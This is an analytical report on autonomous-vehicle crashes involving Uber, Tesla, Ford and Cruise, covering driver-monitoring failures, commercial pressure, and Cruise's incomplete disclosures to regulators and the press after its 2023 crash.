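Managers could have monitored the safety drivers through the driver-facing camera in every test car. Uber said that managers checked the video at random, but it could not document how often, and it acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 safety drivers. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at video of this driver before the crash. Her record was clean, and in late 2017 Uber had given her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

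Uber also had evidence that its safety drivers used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it examined video and identified 18 who had broken its phone policy. It classed phone use at the wheel as a critical offence, punishable by dismissal, but dismissed only nine of them and retrained the rest. The cases show that managers knew about this kind of distraction both before and after they decided to have safety drivers work alone. Uber did not record how many videos it checked, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem was.

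When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber again put two people in each car. The one at the wheel now only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while the other did the tagging and helped keep watch. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours per shift to 4, and required a break after 2 hours instead of 4.5. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

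The timing of such a chime would have determined how much it helped in Tempe. The driver's last look down began 6 seconds before impact. An alert after 3 seconds would have left her 3 seconds, slightly more than Volvo's disabled warning would have given and probably enough to stop. An alert after 5 seconds would have sounded just as she was looking up anyway. The reports to supervisors might have mattered more, because they could have exposed a habit of looking down weeks before the crash happened. The NTSB said only that adding the second person and the new cameras "begins to address" Uber's failures of oversight.

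### Tesla's drivers

Uber could train, watch and dismiss its safety drivers, but a carmaker that sells driver assistance relies on its customers to supervise the system. It can keep them attentive mainly through the design of the car.

The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes. In Williston, Florida (2016) and Delray Beach, Florida (2019), the cars drove into trucks crossing their path. In Culver City, California (2018), a Tesla hit a stationary fire engine, and in Mountain View, California (2018), another hit a highway barrier. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which is mainly about Ford, notes that the probable cause in every earlier investigation of such systems included a driver who was inattentive or distracted because of overreliance on the automation. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone.

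Autopilot measured drivers' attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which reveals little about where they are looking. After the Williston crash, the board found that this was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged. Raji and Dobbe quote this finding to argue that supervision failed in that case as well as technology. In 2017 the board asked six manufacturers to develop something better. By 2026 it had rated five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable.

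NHTSA acted later but had more power. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the agency concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update with stronger alerts as the remedy. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after further crashes involving cars that had received the update.

### Ford's eye-tracking camera

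Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways and uses a camera to track their eyes. The camera measures attention more directly than Tesla's steering-wheel check, and the NTSB called the approach an improvement. But two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed that a driver could pass the camera's check without watching the road.

On 24 February, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car and killed that car's driver. The road was lit, and the stopped car was in view for about 12 seconds. Another motorist had just swerved around it. The Ford's driver had been looking at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station. In the 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

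BlueCruise warned drivers only after they had looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, and even a brief glance back restarted the count. The board estimated that the driver in the San Antonio crash looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The system issued two alerts in that time, after his longer looks away. Euro NCAP's stricter criteria for its top ratings require a car to warn after 3 seconds, and also when short looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The count restarts only after the driver has watched the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver would almost certainly have triggered the cumulative warning.

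The second crash happened on 3 March in Philadelphia, where a Mach-E travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol. For the last 5 seconds before the crash, the car's system recorded her as looking through the windscreen, but a camera image showed part of a rectangular object in her hand, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators sat another driver in the same position, with a phone where the object had been. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen.

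Ford also did not clearly explain to drivers the situation in which it most needed their attention. Because it feared false alarms, as Uber had, it designed the cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle if the car was travelling above 65 mph and its sensors had never registered the vehicle as moving. The owner's manual contained general warnings about the cruise control's limits but did not mention this one. Ford told the board that it would also not expect automatic emergency braking to respond reliably in conditions like those of the two crashes. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph, so avoiding a stopped vehicle was in practice up to the driver.

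The board recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It asked Ford to make similar changes in its new vehicles. But its two probable-cause statements begin with the drivers, and neither mentions the weaknesses of the eye-tracking system. The board listed those weaknesses among its findings, as it did with many of Uber's failures in the Tempe report.

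Even a better monitor may only partly offset a risk that the automation creates. The board cites several studies that found people do more unrelated things and look away for longer when driver assistance is steering. It also cites an IIHS comparison of vehicles from two manufacturers, which found that vehicles with this kind of partial automation did not crash less often than similar vehicles with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking.

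### Cruise's cars without supervisors

Removing safety drivers avoids the problem of their complacency, and Cruise had done this with California's permission before its crash in October 2023. The crash raises the question of whether Cruise removed them too early. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the engineer Philip Koopman (2024), reconstructs the crash from reports that Cruise commissioned, and its timeline can be used to estimate what a person in the car could have done.

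A safety driver's first chance to intervene would have come before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Another car hit her 2.9 seconds earlier, in plain view of the Cruise car's cameras. By one estimate, a safety driver travelling at about 18 mph who took 1.5 seconds to brake fully would have had roughly 11 metres left and needed about 5 to stop. An attentive driver could probably have avoided running her over, but the findings on complacency make it uncertain that a safety driver would have been watching.

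The second opportunity required much less vigilance. The Cruise car stopped after running over the pedestrian, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her for about 7 seconds. Cruise's consultants at Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Even a daydreaming safety driver would probably have felt the collision and braked.

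Cruise's remote assistance could not do the same job because no one was watching the car continuously. Contractors in Arizona connected to it within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They could see and hear that it had hit someone, but the design let it move before they had assessed the scene. The car stopped only because it detected a fault in its own motion, and Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. He argues that it should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again.

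This supports the view that Cruise removed its safety drivers before it had an adequate substitute for what they could do after a collision. One crash cannot show when removing them would have been justified, because that also depends on how often the cars failed without a person on board and how often safety drivers had caught such failures.

### Who was responsible?

Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, over Herzberg's death. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who reviewed the case because local prosecutors had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had said that she was only listening to the television programme and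 was looking at work messages on a company phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed that account against the NTSB's.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the occupants.

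The idea fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment, and would have had several seconds to do so if she had been watching. According to the NTSB, she put a phone within reach before the drive began and then chose to look at it, which Uber's rules forbade. Complacency helps explain why that felt safe to her, but it did not force her to look. The board called her longest look down "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but also concluded that Uber had failed to recognise and control the risk of complacency.

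Blaming the safety driver alone would have done little to prevent another crash. Her replacement would have worked the same long shifts alone, with the same camera that hardly anyone checked. Eighteen other safety drivers had already broken the same rule. Only Uber could restore the second person or install an alert, and it did both within nine months of the crash. Her choice can be enough for a criminal conviction even though the company controls most of the ways to prevent a crash.

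The driver in Ford's Philadelphia crash also faced a criminal charge, homicide while driving under the influence, and was awaiting trial when Newsday reported on the case. Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The jury held him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

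## Did pressure to deploy shape the companies' decisions?

Commercial pressure probably influenced some of Uber's and Cruise's decisions, but the official findings do not establish it. The NTSB's probable cause, contributing factors and 19 findings for the Tempe crash do not mention competition, deadlines or money. Quinn Emanuel's review of Cruise did not cover the company's safety processes. Most of the evidence comes from journalists who interviewed staff and saw some internal documents. The documents are stronger evidence than the interviews because they predate the crashes, while former employees spoke with hindsight, sometimes after losing their jobs. But outsiders know the documents mainly through the passages that reporters chose to quote.

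### Uber's demonstration for its chief executive

Uber said it cut to one safety driver per car so that it could run more cars. That doesn't explain why it wanted more cars on the road, and the NTSB did not discuss the question in its findings.

A 2018 Business Insider investigation described pressure on Uber's self-driving unit, based on internal emails, meeting notes and interviews with seven of the unit's current and former employees. According to these sources, the unit was spending about $600 million a year and lagged behind its rivals, and its leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017, would close it. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride in about April 2018 and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year. Part of this account has separate support. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a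 Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites a New York Times report that Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December. Khosrowshahi also cancelled an April visit to Phoenix, though Uber said the crash was not the reason.

Two internal messages from November 2017 are the most important evidence. In the first, a member of the product team asked engineers to measure riders' experience and allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. In the second, sent two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because sudden manoeuvres could cause a collision if the safety driver and other motorists were not ready for them. A few weeks later the engineers restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

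The timing suggests a link to the demonstration, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses could also make the ride smoother. But the parts of the engineers' message that Business Insider quotes don't mention the demonstration, and the engineers' reason resembles the worry about false alarms that Uber later described to the NTSB. Business Insider's investigation said only that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part" by a wish to please the boss. A follow-up by Matousek and Bort, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, left out the words "may have been".

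Uber was already counting bad experiences before Khosrowshahi arrived. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes an internal report on tests in March 2017, when the cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences on one Arizona road. At that rate, a car would have had five or six on one lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe test route. The cars had presumably improved by November, but one bad experience per ride was still a demanding target for software that Uber's own engineers considered immature.

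Business Insider reports that Uber, in a safety report after the crash, conceded that some of its measures of progress had produced "perverse incentives". Its self-driving unit had treated miles driven without human help as a sign of improvement, which could make safety drivers reluctant to take over. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, although Uber said that few people qualified and that it had since ended the scheme. According to the NTSB, mileage was not a criterion for the safety drivers' own bonuses.

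Khosrowshahi told staff several times at a company meeting that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. This admission of fault does not establish why the engineers restricted the brakes.

### Did Uber need to use lone drivers?

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, doubts that a staff shortage explains the cut to one safety driver per car. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018), he argues that safety drivers are easy to hire and test cars are hard to build, so the cut would mostly save money, which was not a priority for a team with Uber's budget. He thinks it makes more sense if Uber wanted extra miles within weeks, before it could train new drivers, and he suspects that the demonstration was the reason for the hurry.

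The NTSB's staffing figures give his argument some support, at least for the period just before the crash. The Tempe centre had 254 safety drivers for 40 cars. If they all worked 40 hours a week, as the driver in the crash did, there were enough to put two in every car for about 18 hours a day, before allowing for breaks, briefings and absences. That driver had driven for only 234 hours in total. Even if she drove all those hours after she started working alone in late October, they made up less than a third of her working time in that period.

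These calculations are the author's, and they rely on one driver's hours, which may not be typical. They suggest that by March 2018 Uber could have put a second person back in most of its cars without losing many test miles. Drivers may have been scarcer in autumn 2017, when Uber removed the second person.

### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed a warning to the head of the self-driving unit, Eric Meyhofer, its vice-president of software, Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* published the email that December. Its reporter had checked Miller's claims with current and former employees, according to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018).

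Miller wrote in an email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the safety driver or the technology. He added that Uber had not properly vetted or trained several of its drivers and rarely fired those who repeatedly drove badly. Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry* reports that he also called for two people in each car. Uber answered questions about the email with a general statement about returning safely to the road.

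Miller said a car suffered damage "nearly every other day in February", which would be about 14 times that month. But the NTSB listed only 37 earlier crashes and incidents in 18 months while the cars were driving themselves, or about two a month. Miller was probably also counting minor scrapes and damage that happened while people were driving.

The email shows that senior managers received a specific warning about lone safety drivers before one such driver failed to see Elaine Herzberg. It is weaker evidence of commercial pressure, because the passages journalists have quoted concern lax management, and Miller sent it months after Uber had cut the second driver and restricted the brakes. Morris, again relaying the New York Times, reports that some employees raised safety concerns when Uber cut the second driver, which is more relevant to those choices.

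### Cruise's growth in 2023

Cruise was expanding a paid service when its crash happened. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid rides, approved a further expansion after contentious hearings. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to a news report that Koopman cites.

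Evidence about Cruise's internal targets is thinner. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 former employees and contractors. People who worked at Cruise told Mathews that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, became intensely focused on scale in 2023. One said that Cruise aimed to reach $150 million in annual revenue by the end of that year, and that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment. At an illustrative $20 a ride, $150 million would require about 20,000 rides a day. Cruise had 70 driverless cars in San Francisco at the end of 2022, far too few to provide that many rides.

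Staff also knew about defects. Cruise kept a database of "unwanted public interactions", and one former employee thought there were too many of them and said colleagues had told the company the cars were not ready. They described cars that froze in the middle of junctions and could not detect objects close to the ground. Another thought Cruise had launched "a little bit too early". But a third said Cruise had "thoroughly tested" its cars before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. These accounts may all be accurate, since the cars' behaviour could have been acceptable with a handful of them on the road but unacceptable with hundreds.

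Koopman infers from the record of incidents that "business and publicity interests" led Cruise to remove its safety drivers, but he cites no internal document that gives this reason. Cruise had also missed an earlier deadline. It had said it would put robot cars on the road in 2019, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, but did not start charging for rides in San Francisco until 2022.

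### Why Cruise kept driving after the crash

After the crash on 2 October 2023, members of Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, replied that the data did not justify it, according to Mathews's account of the Quinn Emanuel report. Vogt called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", Koopman notes, and weighed it against the cars' overall safety record. By 6:05 p.m. on 3 October, Vogt and West had decided to close the online "war room" for the crisis, although several employees objected that nobody had scheduled further meetings. The driverless cars stayed on California's roads until the state suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Earlier that day, Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had promoted Cruise's expansion plans to financial analysts.

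Vogt's reasoning had some merit. A human driver seldom throws a pedestrian into the path of another car, so a repeat within three weeks was unlikely. But the worst part of the crash was that the Cruise car drove on with a person underneath it. Any car with the same software might have done the same after any collision that left someone under it. The overall safety record contained little information about such a situation. Cruise could have used a stand-down, like Uber's after Tempe, to find out how widely the fault applied.

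The former employee who defended the 2022 testing said that, at that time, Cruise would shrink its fleet or halt it completely over small problems. If that recollection is right, Cruise became less willing to stop as it grew. Its revenue goal is one possible reason. Another is Vogt's belief that the cars would save lives. A former employee said he mentioned road deaths at almost every company meeting. Someone who thinks that each day the cars are off the road means more deaths will want strong evidence before stopping them, even without a revenue target.

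### Stalled cars and the automatic pullover

Koopman suggests that public criticism could have encouraged Cruise's engineers to make the cars pull over quickly after a collision, which is what the car was doing when it dragged the pedestrian. The criticism concerned cars that had repeatedly stopped in traffic and obstructed other vehicles, including emergency services. Koopman presents this explanation as something "one can imagine" and cites no design records.

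The manoeuvre also has an ordinary engineering explanation. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so moving it to the kerb is a sensible default. Koopman calls it desirable to clear the lane quickly, though not straight after a collision. Neither he nor Mathews says when Cruise designed the manoeuvre, so it is unclear whether the criticism came first. If it did, the pressure came partly from city officials who wanted clear streets. That is different from investors demanding growth, although Cruise's expansion made the obstruction worse.

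### Warnings in hindsight

Earlier warnings look clearer after a crash than they did at the time. Uber's software leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week, according to Business Insider, so almost any accident would have had a matching complaint. One developer had worried that a car would kill a toddler in a car park because it was bad at detecting things within a couple of metres. A recurring complaint was that the software mistook the shadows of branches for moving objects. Neither problem caused the Tempe crash. The objections to lone safety drivers are harder to dismiss as hindsight, because staff raised them before the crash and identified the protection that was missing that night.

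Some insiders blamed disorganisation more than ambition. An engineer who worked closely with Meyhofer said that one team would not know when another had disabled a feature, or that a feature had failed on the test track. This fits the NTSB's finding that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman argues that a company will always put its survival above its internal safety goals, so it needs minimum requirements that it meets whatever the cost. Without a formal plan, Uber had little to stop a deadline from overriding a safeguard.

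Uber's behaviour after the crash also suggests that deadlines alone did not determine its choices. In September 2018 the unit's senior leaders heard that they needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents seen by Business Insider. Yet before it resumed testing that December, Uber restored the safeguards it had removed. By then, a death, two safety reviews and a federal investigation had given the company much stronger reasons to avoid weak safeguards.

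### Waymo's pace

Waymo competed with both companies and did not always move more slowly than they did. In October 2018 it became the first company with a California permit to test without a human in the car, according to Consumer Watchdog. But it started selling rides in San Francisco later than Cruise, which launched the city's first paid robotaxi service in 2022.

Waymo's cars appear to have been more capable when it received that permit. Waymo (2019) reports that its cars drove 1.2 million miles in California in 2018 and roughly doubled their average distance between disengagements, to about 11,000 miles. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. Consumer Watchdog reports one human intervention every 5,205 miles for Cruise and 2.6 interventions per mile for Uber. Uber's rate was more than 10,000 times Cruise's, a gap so large that the companies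 must have counted different things. Waymo argues that disengagements alone are a poor measure of progress.

Waymo also used lone safety drivers. Gizmodo reports that one fell asleep, accidentally switched off the automated system and crashed. Templeton defends Waymo's use of them because its technology was nearly ready to drive without anyone on board. But because of automation complacency, better technology does not by itself make one person an adequate backup.

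Google's programme, which became Waymo, had taken serious risks earlier. In 2011, according to a New Yorker account quoted by Gizmodo, Anthony Levandowski, then a leader of the project, changed the software to allow forbidden routes and took a colleague for a drive. Their car boxed in another vehicle, which spun off the motorway, and the colleague suffered a spinal injury. They did not go back to check on the other driver, and nobody told the police that an automated car had contributed. Levandowski later led Uber's self-driving unit until 2017. The contrast with Waymo's later conduct suggests that management matters as well as competition, though Waymo also had years more experience by then.

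Waymo started selling rides in San Francisco after Cruise did, but the delay did not shut it out of the market. By April 2025, Uber was offering rides in Waymo's driverless cars in Austin, according to Semafor's *Uber CEO* (2025). Managers at Uber and Cruise could not have known this would happen when they made their decisions, and a company with less money than Waymo might not have survived the wait.

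## What did Cruise withhold after its 2023 crash, and what followed?

On the morning after its San Francisco crash, Cruise told regulators that a hit-and-run driver had thrown a pedestrian into the path of its driverless car. It did not tell them that the car had stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet, although more than 100 employees had already heard about it. Cruise sent NHTSA a video of the dragging that afternoon, but it left the dragging out of two written reports to the agency and kept giving journalists a false account. By the end of 2024, Cruise had lost its permit, much of its leadership and its parent company's funding.

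### How the car came to drag her

The pedestrian entered a crosswalk against a red light at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her back into the Cruise car's lane. Exponent reconstructed the rest of the crash from the car's data, in an analysis attached to the Quinn Emanuel review that Cruise (2024) filed with the state.

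The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software used its most recent record of nearby objects to work out which part of the car had taken the impact. Just before the collision, the car's lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the frontal collision as a side collision.

That mistake determined what the car did next. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was supposed to pull over and stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. The car moved off again almost at once and reached 7.7 mph before the software registered her body's interference with a wheel as a fault and stopped the car.

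Cruise blamed the Nissan's driver for the crash. The driver did cause the first impact, but the Cruise car might still have avoided hitting the pedestrian afterwards. Exponent wrote in its summary that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman points to a calculation in the body of the same document that suggests otherwise. The pedestrian landed about 21.5 feet in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking when she landed would have prevented the collision.

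The author calculates that stopping in that distance from 18.4 mph would require braking at about 5 m/s², or about 7 m/s² if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. A car can brake that hard on a dry road. A human driver could hardly have reacted in time, but automated driving systems are supposed to react faster. The software sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact.

### Who at Cruise knew, and when

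The contract remote assistance operators in Arizona may have known first, because they connected to the car while it was still dragging the pedestrian. A Cruise employee interviewed them on 10 and 12 October. According to the employee's notes, one operator said "You could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts. The firm learned of the operators only after Cruise's layoffs in December, and by then one declined an interview and the other did not respond.

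A contractor at the scene also partly understood what had happened. He took more than 100 photos and videos, and saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the images to the usual Slack channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The images were in an internal database by 2:23 a.m., but its records do not show who looked at them.

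Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor and did not raise it to the highest level until 11:31 p.m. More than 200 employees then joined the online "war room". Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and employees there soon focused almost entirely on correcting those stories. Cruise did not mention the dragging in the press statement it issued at 12:53 a.m.

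Apart from the contractor's images, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging on the night of the crash. Its review also says that no other "Cruise employee" had looked at the remote assistance data before an engineer did early the next morning. Koopman warns that readers can easily misunderstand this statement. It does not cover the remote operators, who were contractors.

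That engineer was Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity. At 3:45 a.m. he wrote in the war room's Slack channel that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood replied that he believed so. There were 77 employees in the channel at the time.

Staff discussed the movement at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. During the meeting, Gil West, the chief operating officer, passed the news to six other senior leaders, including Kyle Vogt. Vogt responded by proposing to simulate how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful". Dan Luu, who writes about technology companies, transcribed the exchange in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

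A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging and was ready at 2:14 a.m. Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished processing all the car's other data. Even so, Cruise had the footage more than three hours before it first briefed officials.

News of the dragging did not reach everyone at Cruise who needed it. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) without knowing about it. Two of the four employees who briefed city agencies that afternoon had never seen the full video. One of them recalled thinking, as it played for the officials, "what the hell, why is the car moving again".

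### What each audience received

Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and wait for questions, which employees described as letting the video "speak for itself". Wood presented it remotely at each meeting over a poor home internet connection. The table summarises what each audience received, including the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | How the dragging came up |
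|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 10:05 a.m. | Full video, played twice with connection problems | Cruise did not mention it; the mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Full video, which froze or went blank; a copy at 1:40 p.m. | Cruise did not mention it |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed: the full video with glitches, or footage that ended at the first stop | Cruise did not mention it; the DMV heard from another agency |
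| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call, with or without an offer of the video | Cruise did not mention it; it sent the video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire agencies, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played several times without problems | Officials saw it and asked; Cruise confirmed it |
| Journalists | A 21-second clip that ended at the impact | Cruise did not mention it until a blog post on 24 October |

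The team that briefed NHTSA had expected to discuss the dragging. At a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue" and said Cruise would need to explain it. Wood had an answer ready. But during the briefing the video kept failing, and he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from NHTSA or Cruise brought up why the car had moved.

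Someone at that meeting remarked that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Attendees disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said it first. They were probably discussing the rescue, but Cruise's staff did not add that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath. Weeks later, some of them worried that they had given NHTSA the impression that the car had stayed still.

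It remains unclear whether the DMV saw the full video. Most of the Cruise employees who were there and could remember told Quinn Emanuel that Wood played all of it, though one agreed with the DMV that he did not. Ten days later, when Cruise showed a different compilation, a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The official may have meant the full video or one of two shorter clips that Luu lists, which also used nine cameras but did not show the dragging.

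A sworn statement by the CPUC's analyst, published by the CPUC (2023), could support the DMV. She said that DMV staff told her agency on 11 October that they wanted a longer video than Cruise had shared. This does not settle the matter either, because the DMV had just asked for footage from a minute before the impact until police had the car disabled, which would be longer than the full video.

The same analyst swore that Cruise never offered her any video on 3 October. Cruise's representative said he offered it and she declined. On 10 October, before the dispute began, a colleague of his wrote that Cruise had offered the video. Quinn Emanuel accepted that note as some corroboration, but heard only Cruise's side.

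Cruise's staff soon had reason to think the officials had missed the dragging, whatever the video showed. At 12:13 p.m., just after the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel discussed it with a colleague in messages that Luu transcribes. She wrote that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". She may have been worried that Cruise had not been clear, or about what would happen when the regulators found out. Other employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard of colleagues who felt lucky that the DMV had not noticed.

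When the video played properly, as it did for the city agencies at 3:30 p.m., officials noticed at once that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Showing the video could therefore inform officials of the dragging, but only if it played properly and they kept watching. Senior managers never compared what happened in the day's meetings, so they didn't learn that only one audience had asked about the dragging.

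Cruise gave journalists a false statement as well as an incomplete video. Its background notes said the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The communications staff drafted the statement shortly after midnight, not knowing it was wrong. Senior members of the team had learned it was wrong by about 7 a.m. but kept sending it out well into the afternoon. CNBC, ABC News and other outlets published versions of it.

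Senior leaders had discussed correcting the record that morning and decided against it. One employee recalled the argument that Cruise would lose credibility by editing its statement. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". On 5 October, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a city politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the claim the next day.

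### The written reports to NHTSA

The Standing General Order required Cruise to file a written report within one day of learning of the crash and an update on the tenth day. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A Cruise paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved his draft, although one of them had discussed the dragging that morning. Staff changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding what the car did afterwards. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after it sent NHTSA the full video.

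For the ten-day report, Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues on Slack for updates on the incident and on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no" about her condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. He also checked the incident database, found no updates, and told NHTSA there were none. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates this filing to 11 October, five days after Forbes published the story. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in a crash report on 3 November.

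A Cruise lawyer later drafted a defence of the first report, arguing that the order's purpose was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred and that the agency already had the video. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the form's clear request for post-crash details. A written account might also have helped officials know what to look for in the video.

Cruise had also filed incomplete reports before the October ones. When the company reviewed its earlier filings for NHTSA, it found four that needed more detail about the automated system or the incident. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. They suggest that Cruise's reporting was weak before it faced a crisis.

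### Was the omission deliberate?

Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It reasoned that the company's conduct would have made little sense as a plan to hide the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to city agencies that could pass the facts on to the state. Before the NHTSA meeting, employees chose the full version because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball".

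This argument fits the morning's plan better than what happened after it failed. By early afternoon, some employees knew that regulators had not noticed the dragging, and they could have corrected that with a phone call. Quinn Emanuel accepted that two senior employees were relieved about the DMV but said this did not establish an intent to deceive "in the first instance". Even without that initial intent, employees could still have decided later to leave a false impression in place.

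Quinn Emanuel's finding also concerns Cruise's dealings with regulators, not the public. The firm's evidence about Cruise's dealings with the press is much more damaging, because communications staff repeated a statement after learning that it was false. The firm called the journalists' complaints legitimate.

Koopman advises readers to assume that both Quinn Emanuel and Exponent presented Cruise as favourably as they could, because the company wanted to regain trust. For example, Quinn Emanuel's conclusions stressed that Cruise had left the one-day report to a paralegal with little oversight, although the law firm's own evidence shows that two senior people approved the text. Neither firm's mandate covered Cruise's wider safety practices, so neither examined whether Cruise should have been operating without safety drivers.

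Luu came to a more mixed view after reading the whole report, in which he thought Cruise looked both better and worse than in the news coverage. He had read five news stories about the report and suspected that four of the writers had not read it. He also argued that the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. He offers no comparable cases in these notes. Even if he is right, Cruise was operating cars on public roads under an order to report crashes, so the software industry's usual habits were a poor standard for judging it.

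Federal prosecutors judged the written report more harshly, and it was the basis of the charge that Cruise resolved in November 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California treated the report as false because Cruise left out details that the form required and did not correct the omission ten days later. The office's announcement acknowledges the main facts in Cruise's favour, which are that technical problems interrupted the video on 3 October and that Cruise sent NHTSA a copy the same day.

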